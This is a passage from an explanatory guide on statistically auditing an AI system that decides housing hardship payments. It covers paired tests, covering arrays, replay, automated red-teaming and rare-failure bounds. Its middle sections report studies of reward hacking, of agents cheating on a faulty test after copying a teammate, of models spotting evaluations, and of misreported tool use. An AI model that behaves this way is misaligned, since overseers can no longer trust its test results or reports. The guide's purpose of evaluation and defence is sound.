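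They also tested whether their method could detect an effect by planting disparities of known size in the medical rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the charity study's in hiring, but not in lending or medicine. The hardship auditor can run the same kind of check by reversing some of the stored decisions for one group, without telling the analyst which, and seeing whether the analysis finds them.

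The order of the candidates affected the rankings at least as much as any group difference that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. They also nearly reported that rewording the instructions biased the models against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but then noticed that the two groups had received different applications. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01. Even a careful auditor can make this mistake by dropping some pairs because of errors and then comparing the averages of the remaining files.

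A name is also a weak signal of who somebody is. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. The department should therefore vary how tenants write as well as their names. Even then, a paired test covers only the features that the testers thought to change.

### Covering combinations of features

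Some failures occur only when a case combines two or more features. The hardship system might handle self-employed tenants correctly, and also tenants whose income recently fell, but wrongly refuse tenants who are in both groups. Testing each feature separately would miss this.

Software testers can choose cases with a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any group of settings of a chosen size. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example with four yes-or-no settings. Testing every combination of all four would take 16 tests, but five are enough to include every combination of values for any two settings.

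The saving grows with the number of features. For ten yes-or-no features, six tests are enough, according to the table of smallest known arrays by Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*. They also explain how to build the array. The first file has "no" for every feature. Each feature is then "yes" in three of the other five files, and since there are exactly ten ways to choose three files from five, each of the ten features gets a different three:

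| File | Features set to "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Features A and J, for example, are both "yes" in file 4. Only A is "yes" in file 2, only J in file 5, and neither in file 1. Every other pair of features also has all four combinations, because two different sets of three files out of five always overlap and neither contains the other.

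These six files can still miss a failure that depends on three features. Let A mean that the tenant is self-employed, B that her income fell last month, and C that she lives with a partner who works. Suppose the system wrongly refuses tenants when A and B are "yes" and C is "no". A and B are both "yes" only in files 2 and 3, and C is "yes" in both, so none of the six files would reveal the failure. Three yes-or-no features have eight possible combinations, so six files cannot cover them all.

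Twelve files would cover every combination of three features, and 24 would cover every combination of four. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, recommend going beyond pairs to catch failures that occur only when several components interact. NIST reports that testing combinations of up to six settings is enough to find all the errors in most software packages. For ten features, that would take about 100 files, a tenth of the full 1,024.

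Relying on that figure for a language model would be risky. In ordinary software, two incompatible settings often cause a crash whatever the other settings are, but a language model weighs everything in the file, so the other eight features may outweigh the harmful pair. If the tenant in file 2 also has a letter confirming a large new contract, the system may grant the payment despite its fault. The auditor can reduce this problem by building the 12 files several times from different real letters, and by running each file more than once in case the failure is intermittent.

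The auditor also needs to know what the right decision would be. Five officers could work this out by each spending 20 minutes on each of 12 files, which would take 20 hours of staff time that the department can spare. The officers should first remove combinations that make no sense, such as a tenant who lives alone and has a partner at home. The auditor then has to rearrange the array so that it still covers the remaining pairs or triples. If the system fails on one file, the auditor can change its features one at a time to find out which were responsible.

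The array includes rare combinations of features as often as common ones, so the auditor can't use the results to estimate a failure rate. One failure in 12 files does not mean that the system fails 8% of tenants. The array also covers only the features on the auditor's list, which may omit much of what matters in a letter.

### Replaying real cases

To estimate how often the system will fail in ordinary use, the auditor needs the requests that tenants really send. The department could count failures after it switches to a new model, but some tenants would already have been wrongly refused. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate such rates in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the method in five steps:

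1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, count how often it occurs, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

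The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or misreporting the results of a tool.

The typical forecast was fairly close, with a median error of 1.5 times according to OpenAI. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

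Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the tests they would use to judge them, on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

The main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates of misbehaviour more accurately than assuming that every rate stays the same from one model to the next. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but some of its errors were large. It did better on the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for eight.

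A second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. The forecasts of 20 April did so comfortably (p = 0.006). The team then corrected a mistake that had made the competing forecasts look worse than they were, and the simulation still won, but much more narrowly (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final result as confirmation. They also looked back at the larger changes in forbidden content across several releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. This is encouraging for a department about to replace its model, which mainly needs to know what will get worse.

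To find out where the errors came from, the team also had GPT-5.4 reply again to its own users' conversations. This test used the right messages, so any remaining gap came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real service, which caused most of the largest errors. Without these differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

The housing department can make the same check by replaying last month's requests through the model that decided them and comparing the two sets of decisions. With a flip rate of 10%, about 10% should differ. If 18% differ, something in the replay is wrong. Perhaps the system looks up each tenant's rent balance today instead of the balance on the day of the request. The department has to fix this before it uses the replay to test a new model.

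Replay is harder when a system takes many actions with outside tools. Letting an untested model act on live accounts could cause the harm that the audit is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, when a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

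Replay can find only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For kinds of misbehaviour nobody had listed, Williams and colleagues set a higher threshold of about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed their search would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. The department has only 40,000 requests a year, and its panel can read a small share of the replayed decisions. The panel could start with requests on which the old and new models disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, since both models may be wrong even when they agree.

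Past requests also exclude anyone who never applied. If an advice centre has been telling people on irregular contracts not to apply, the stored files will include few of their requests, and auditors who replay those files will learn little about how the system would treat them.

#### When outsiders have no private data

A tenants' group or a journalist cannot replay the department's files. OpenAI tested whether public conversations could serve instead, using WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. GPT-5-series models wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates of how often a model would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from the company's own recent data. Predictions from the public data about which of two models would misbehave less in a given way were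 right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that forecasting errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which old chats rarely contain. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

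A local advice centre could build a small collection of its own by asking clients for permission to reuse their letters. The letters would come only from people who sought help, so the centre would have to be cautious about applying its results to all tenants. It would also need the department's permission to run the letters through the system.

### Searching for failures

Some failures are too rare for a replay to catch but serious enough that the department wants to know whether they can happen. The auditor can have people try to cause them. For example, three housing advisers might spend a day writing letters from invented tenants, trying to find one the system wrongly refuses. If they discover that it counts a loan from a relative as income, the auditor can find every stored request that mentions such a loan, have the panel read 100 of them, and estimate how many tenants the fault has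 affected.

Skilled people are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models for this work. In Petri, a widely used tool, an auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and imitates any tools, trying to get the tested model to misbehave. Other models then score the conversation.

Those scores depend heavily on the auditing model's setup. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test two models on coding tasks, with two different models as auditors. The behaviours they looked for included reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. They ran about 20 audits for each combination and scored each audit from 1 to 10. Some auditors received a real software project as inspiration, some received records of how the tested model had behaved on a related benchmark, and some received nothing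 extra.

When Grok 4.5 audited a copy of itself, the average score for reward hacking was 4.8 with nothing extra, 1.3 with the software project and 9.1 with the benchmark records. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5, the average was 1.7 with nothing extra and 6.1 with the records. Grok 4.5 was the tested model throughout, so a reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that it hardly ever cheats or that it cheats flagrantly.

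Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues replaced the records with the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The abstract probably gave the auditors a better idea of what to look for and how to provoke it, rather than teaching them what this particular model tends to do. The increase disappeared when the same behaviour was described in different terms. For two other behaviours, going along with harmful instructions and giving in to a user who is wrong, neither the records nor the abstract had a consistent effect.

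High scores from an automated search are therefore useful mainly as leads, which someone can check by reading the conversation to see whether the failure is real. Low scores are much harder to interpret, because the auditing model may not have found the right approach. The department should try at least two auditing models, with and without background material, and report every configuration it tried.

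Overall scores may also not reflect the rare, serious failures that such tools target. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved in ordinary WildChat conversations. For the 11 models that also had Petri results, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. This may be because models that behave well in everyday conversations also behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious reading, that common faults, such as inventing facts, largely determine both rankings. If so, a good overall score would be weak evidence that a model avoids the serious failures.

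### Making tests resemble real use

Results from any of these methods can mislead if the system behaves differently during a test, which can happen when it recognises the test, as models often can. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It classified 99–100% of conversations from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the tests were easy to spot because they looked like exam questions or coding exercises.

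A model is especially likely to recognise a paired test if it receives both versions at once. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications under different names, the models tied them every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so they may have given ties simply because the applications were otherwise identical, not because they recognised a test. In either case, the ties don't show how the models would rank real candidates, whose applications always differ. The hardship auditor should submit the two versions on different days, mixed in with ordinary requests.

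A model's surroundings can also change its behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. An agent could pass this test only by writing code to exploit it, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

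When agents running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in every case.

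Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, a second model checked the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. The record may have encouraged cheating partly by making it seem permitted and partly by showing agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. A small difference in the instructions also mattered. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

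The models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to other work. But testing a single agent with an empty record would have underestimated how much most of these models cheat in a team.

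The hardship system could have a similar problem if the department lets it consult earlier decisions. Suppose a tenant was refused for not sending a bank statement that they had in fact sent, and an officer marked the case as closed. The system might copy that reasoning in later cases. An auditor who tests each file on a fresh copy of the system, with no earlier decisions to consult, would not see this. The auditor should copy the store of past decisions as well as the instructions, add a few closed cases with bad reasoning to the copy, and measure whether failures become more common in the files that follow.

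An artificial test can exaggerate a problem as well as hide one. In experiments by Slater and colleagues, giving the auditor a real software project lowered the scores for reward hacking. The tested model may have behaved better in a believable setting, or the project may have narrowed the range of scenarios the auditor devised.

### Which method to use

The hardship auditor needs all four methods, because each answers a different question:

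| Question | Method | In the hardship audit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one feature, such as a name, change the decision? | Paired tests | 400 pairs with English and Pakistani names, and 400 with two English names | Features nobody thought to vary |
| Do listed features cause failures when they occur together? | Combinatorial design | 12 files covering every three of ten features, rebuilt from several letters | Larger combinations, and facts that are not on the list |
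| How often will the system fail in ordinary use, and would a new model fail more often? | Replay of real cases | A year's stored requests, with the panel reading a sample | Rare failures, new circumstances and people who never applied |
| Can a particular serious failure happen at all? | Search by people or models | Three advisers for a day, and at least two auditing models | How common the failure is, and anything the searchers fail to provoke |

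## Estimating how often rare failures will occur

Suppose the hardship auditor replays a random sample of 3,000 of last year's requests and looks for one serious failure, refusing a tenant whose letter describes violence at home. Two officers read the letters behind all the refusals and find no such case. A system that fails this way 20 times a year would still pass this test 22% of the time, so the department can't conclude that its system never does.

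### What a clean test proves

If the system fails on a share p of requests, each random request passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The auditor wants the highest p that could still plausibly have produced a clean result. The usual cut-off is the p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

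Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound. An auditor who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low at most about 5% of the time. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, or 40 tenants a year. If the officers had found one failure, the bound would be about 4.7/n, or 63 tenants a year.

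The number of tests grows quickly as the failure gets rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figures, to which the table adds what each rate would mean for the department:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tenants a year | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Fewer than 1 | 299,572 |

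The last row would take more than seven years of requests. If the department can't accept even one such refusal a year, testing will not show whether the system meets that standard, and the department would do better to add a rule that sends every letter mentioning violence to an officer.

Clean results are still good evidence about common failures. Kaur uses AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, to compare two possible failure rates, one twice the other. Suppose someone thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. If the model then gets through all 520 prompts without failing, their probability for the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 43%.

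Medicine regulators use the rule of three. A European Commission guideline from 2009 applies it to side effects that never occurred in a drug's trials but that doctors reported after its launch. If 3,600 people took part in the trials, the worst plausible rate is 3/3,600, or 1 in 1,200, and the company has to classify the side effect as "rare", the category between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that this can make such effects look more frequent than they are. An audit can overstate failures in the same way. If a test of only 300 requests finds no failures, the upper bound is still 400 tenants a year. The bound is that high because the test was small, and the true number may be lower.

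The rule also assumes that the officers notice every failure. If they recognise 70% of the letters that describe violence, because some tenants only hint at it, the bound rises to 3/(0.7 × 3,000), or 57 tenants a year.

A language model could read the letters instead, but its false alarms would cause a different problem. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for the share of decisions that an imperfect grader will flag:

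share flagged = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × p

Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good decisions. It would flag about 33 of the 3,000 decisions if the system fails once in 1,000, and about 30 if the system never fails. These totals are too close to distinguish the two cases, so officers would have to read the flagged letters.

### When the tests are not independent

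The auditor might instead run 300 files ten times each. This also makes 3,000 tests, but ten runs of one file provide much less information than one run each of ten different files. If the system always handles a particular file correctly, running it again adds no information.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one file are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, here the files. The auditor has already put this share at 80% for grants, so ρ = 0.8. With m runs per file, the design effect shows how much the repetition inflates the variance of an average:

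design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2

The 3,000 runs are therefore equivalent to about 3,000 / 8.2 = 366 independent tests. This raises the upper bound from 0.1% to 3/366, or about 0.8%, which is 328 tenants a year instead of 40.

This is an approximation, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, while the rule of three is based on the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each file its own probability of failure. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.6%. The correlation is also a guess, because it comes from grants. Violent-home refusals might be more or less consistent from run to run, and a test with no failures cannot show which.

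More runs of the same files would barely help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated runs of one item can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent tests. At ρ = 0.8, the limit is 1.25 tests per file, or 375 for all 300 files. Running each file 100 times instead of 10 would cost ten times as much and raise the total only from 366 to 374. Repeated runs are worth paying for to find unstable files, but the auditor should spend the money on different files to bound the rate of a rare failure.

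Test files generated from a few originals cause the same problem. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules. Results on questions from the same rule had an average correlation of about 0.9. This gave a design effect of about 40, so the whole test was only as informative as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for the correlation widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. An auditor who rewrites each of 300 letters in ten styles should expect a similar loss of precision.

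### The typical case and the worst case

An average failure rate does not show how the risk is spread across files. Suppose one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any file, while another always fails on one file in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both fail about 40 tenants a year, and both are equally likely to pass a test of 3,000 files run once each. If the first system fails a tenant, she will almost certainly reach an officer by resubmitting her letter, but the second will refuse her every time.

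Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore separate three measures of risk, each of which the department could apply to a year's requests. The worst-query risk is the highest chance of failure for any single file. The behaviour frequency is the share of files whose chance of failure exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one failure occurs during the year:

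aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

Here p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> are the chances of failure for the n files. If each of 40,000 files had a 1 in 40,000 chance of failure, the aggregate risk would be 63%. The risk to a typical tenant would be very small, but the department would probably still have at least one failure to answer for.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest files

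Jones and colleagues forecast these risks from small test sets. Instead of recording whether each query passed, they measure its probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. They then convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a straight-line relationship among the highest scores:

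ln(share of queries with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to estimate how high the scores would go in a much larger set.

The hardship auditor might run 1,000 files 100 times each. Suppose that one file in 100 fails at least 1% of the time (10<sup>−2</sup>), and one in 1,000 fails at least 10% of the time (10<sup>−1</sup>). If the same line fits larger numbers of files, each tenfold increase in the number of files halves the exponent. The forecast failure rate is then 10<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 32%, for the riskiest file in 10,000, and about 47% for the riskiest in a year's 40,000 requests. The auditor would learn that some tenant probably has a nearly even chance of being wrongly refused, even though running each of the 1,000 files only once would probably have produced no failures.

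Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

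Underestimating how often a failure will occur is usually worse than overestimating it, because the department would then leave a dangerous fault in place. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues ran each query at least 100 times and counted the harmful answers, as an auditor would. They correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time in 75% of cases.

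The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Because the method uses only ten scores, a different random sample can give quite a different forecast. The 40-fold extrapolation from 1,000 files to 40,000 is modest compared with the largest that Jones and colleagues tried, which was about a thousandfold.

### Making failures more common and correcting for it

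Failures often cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small models about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems, changing only the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. An auditor who knows where failures cluster can use importance sampling, which means testing more cases there and then reducing their weight in the result to match how common they are.

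Suppose the department's advisers suspect that the system mishandles loans from relatives, which one letter in 100 mentions. The auditor tests 300 letters that mention such a loan and 300 that do not, and finds six failures, all in the first group. The failure rate among letters that mention such loans is 2%. These letters make up 1% of requests, so the fault affects about 0.02% of all requests, or eight tenants a year. A random sample of 600 letters would have included about six that mention such loans and would probably have missed the fault. Finding no failures in the 300 other letters is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% among letters of that kind.

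Kim and colleagues had a program learn where the failures were, and in one case it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary random sampling. This was possible because each problem had a known answer and a short list of parts that could be changed, but tenants' letters have neither.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to the model's answers. They keep the input fixed and ask how often the model would respond harmfully if somebody submitted it thousands of times. First they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed adjustment to its internal calculations. They then collect answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the real model is to write it:

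estimated risk = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × P<sub>real</sub>(answer) / P<sub>unsafe</sub>(answer)

If the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 runs, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them, the real model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. An auditor who ran the real model 500 times instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

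The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct runs per question but used only a tenth to a twentieth as many runs. Repeated runs also revealed risks that could not be seen from a single answer. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions, but with 10,000 random runs per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Ordinary rewording changed these risks by several orders of magnitude. For one question, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is far too small to check with 10,000 runs, but the general finding means that an audit's estimate for one tenant's letter may be a poor guide to the risk for another tenant who describes the same situation in different words.

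Angell and colleagues need to alter a copy of the model, so a department that rents its model cannot use their method. They also rely on a grading model that can make mistakes, and they tested only models that answer without a separate reasoning step. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no unsafe version of the model. It pauses the real model partway through its answers and gives more of the remaining runs to the partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. It still has to read the model's internal signals to choose those partial answers.

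### Estimating from outside

An auditor who can only submit prompts and read the answers can use a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It breaks one rare event into several more common steps. The auditor needs a severity score for each answer, such as its length if the concern is a model that keeps writing and runs up costs. The procedure is as follows:

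1. Generate 1,000 prompts from a fixed random process and score the answers.
2. Keep the most severe 10%, and note the score that separates them from the rest.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts, keeping only changes whose answers still reach that score, until there are 1,000 again.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of the answers reach the target severity, then multiply the shares.

One test estimated how often Qwen3-14B gives an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. In the first group of answers, 10% had at least 440 tokens. In the next group, 10% had at least 645, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000. Multiplying these shares (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33) gives an estimate of about 1 in 300, based on 2,800 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort reached 20,000 tokens on about 1 prompt in 3,000, and GPT-5.4 at its highest effort did so on about 1 in 76.

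The random process uses a second, smaller model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, which may not make sense. Sonnet's provider blocked 73% of these prompts with its safety filter. When Eshra and colleagues changed the smaller model, which changed the mix of prompts, some estimates moved by up to a factor of 100. They therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in real use. The method agreed with direct sampling in the four configurations they tested, but they do not claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

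The hardship auditor could replace the random strings with a program that writes realistic letters, but the estimated failure rate would apply only to that program's letters. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as answers get closer to failure. If each answer is scored only as pass or fail, the auditor can't choose the worst 10% in the first round. The auditor could instead run each letter ten times and use the number of refusals as the score.

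### What no estimate covers

All these estimates depend on a reference set, the collection of cases from which the auditor draws tests. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of cases puts no upper limit on failures in another, since all the failures may be in cases that the first set hardly contains. Self-employed, recently bereaved tenants make up one applicant in 2,000, so even a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 22% chance of including none of them. The system could then fail all 20 who apply each year without affecting the result.

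A group that appears in the sample may still have too few requests for a useful bound. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 sampled requests come from people writing in a second language, and the test finds no failures. The rule of three applies to each group separately, so the upper bound on this group's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the group sends 4,000 requests a year, the test result is consistent with up to 40 failures a year.

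The failure rate can also change because different people apply. Suppose the system handles 40,000 requests a year and fails 5% of tenants on irregular contracts and nobody else. If these tenants send 1% of the requests, it fails 20 of them a year. An advice centre then encourages them to apply, and their share rises to 10% of the same total. The system now fails 200 a year, although nobody has altered it. An auditor who has measured the failure rate for each group can recalculate the total from the new shares, but cannot account for a group they never identified.

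Engineers knew about these limits long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test results hold only for the environment that the tests represent, and that a repair can introduce new faults. If the department rewrites the instructions after the auditor finds a failure, or the provider replaces the model, the earlier clean results no longer count towards the bound. Rerunning the same 3,000 files would show whether a repair fixed the known failure. But the department may have adjusted the instructions until those files passed, so the auditor needs a fresh sample for a new bound. Failures that these tests miss have to be found among live decisions.

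### Writing the failure rate in the report

The head of service learns almost nothing from the statement "The system made no serious errors in testing", because it could describe 30 tests or 30,000. The European Commission's guideline similarly bars companies from claiming that a medicine lacks a particular side effect or is "well tolerated".

A failure rate needs a numerator, a denominator and a clear unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's published description of its Claude 2 model, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers could not work out how often a user would receive a harmful response. In the hardship audit, "three failures" could likewise mean that three tenants' files failed or that one tenant's file failed in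 three runs.

The auditor should also say whether the rate describes the tested files or all requests like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate quantities, and the rate for all requests is always less certain. If a deliberate search found a failure, the report should describe the failure without giving a rate.

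For the 3,000 single runs, the auditor could write:

In March the auditor submitted a random sample of 3,000 of last year's 40,000 requests to the system then in use, once each. Two officers read the letters from all the refused applicants and found none that described violence at home. If future requests resemble last year's, and officers recognise every such letter, the system could wrongly refuse up to 1 in 1,000 applicants in this way, or 40 a year. This is a 95% upper bound, the highest rate consistent with the test, rather than a forecast. For people writing in a second language, who sent 300 of the sampled requests, the bound is 1 in 100. These figures do not cover kinds of case missing from the sample, and they no longer apply if the model or its instructions change.

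If the auditor had run 300 files ten times each, the report would give both numbers, the assumed correlation of 0.8, and a bound of about 0.8%, or 0.6% from the beta-binomial model. It would also give the bound for a correlation of 1, where the ten runs of a file count as a single test. That bound is 3/300, or 1%, and does not depend on guessing how failures repeat.

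## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

A failure rate cannot show whether the system treated a particular tenant properly. If Mr Pratt appeals against a refusal, nobody can recalculate the result from a formula, and the model may have changed since. The records the department stored on the day of the decision are therefore the main evidence of how the refusal came about, and nobody can create them afterwards.

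### What to store

Suppose the system proposes to refuse Mr Pratt on 3 March and an officer confirms the refusal. The decision record is the stored material from which someone can later reconstruct that one decision:

| Item | Question it answers | Mr Pratt's record |
|---|---|---|
| Full input, as the model received it | What did the system have to go on? | Every page of his letter and payslip |
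| Anything the system looked up | Were the facts right on that day? | A rent balance of −£1,400 on 3 March, and version 7 of the policy guidance |
| Instructions | What had the department told the model to do? | Version 12 |
| Model version and settings | Which system decided? | The provider's dated version name, the temperature and the content filter |
| Every step, including retries and blocked answers | Was this the model's first answer? | One run, with nothing blocked |
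| Output | What did the system decide, and what reason did it give? | Refuse, because the arrears are likely to build up again |
| What the reviewer saw and changed | Did a person have the facts? | A three-line summary that left out his partner's departure, and no change |

When Mr Pratt appeals in June, the auditor can tell from this record that the refusal broke none of the five fixed rules and that the rent balance was correct. The refusal was still a failure, because the panel would defend only a referral. The auditor can also find a possible cause in the record. Version 12 of the instructions told the model to refuse when arrears were likely to build up again, and it mentioned referrals only for tenants with an eviction hearing. The officer might have caught the mistake, but her screen did not show that Mr Pratt's partner had left. Because every record carries a version number, the department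 can find the other refusals under version 12 and reopen those where the tenant had lost a second wage.

The department has to store the text that went to the model, not a link to the tenant's file. By June, Mr Pratt's file will contain a new balance and perhaps new letters, so an auditor who followed the link would judge the March decision on facts from June.

### Five conditions for a usable record

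*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict on an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending emails or making payments. The verdict covers what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Each of these five parts depends on a separate condition, and a record can meet four of the conditions but fail the other.

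Action recoverability means that the record contains every action that matters, with enough detail to reconstruct it. If the log records a lookup of Mr Pratt's rent balance but not the balance returned, nobody can reconstruct that action.

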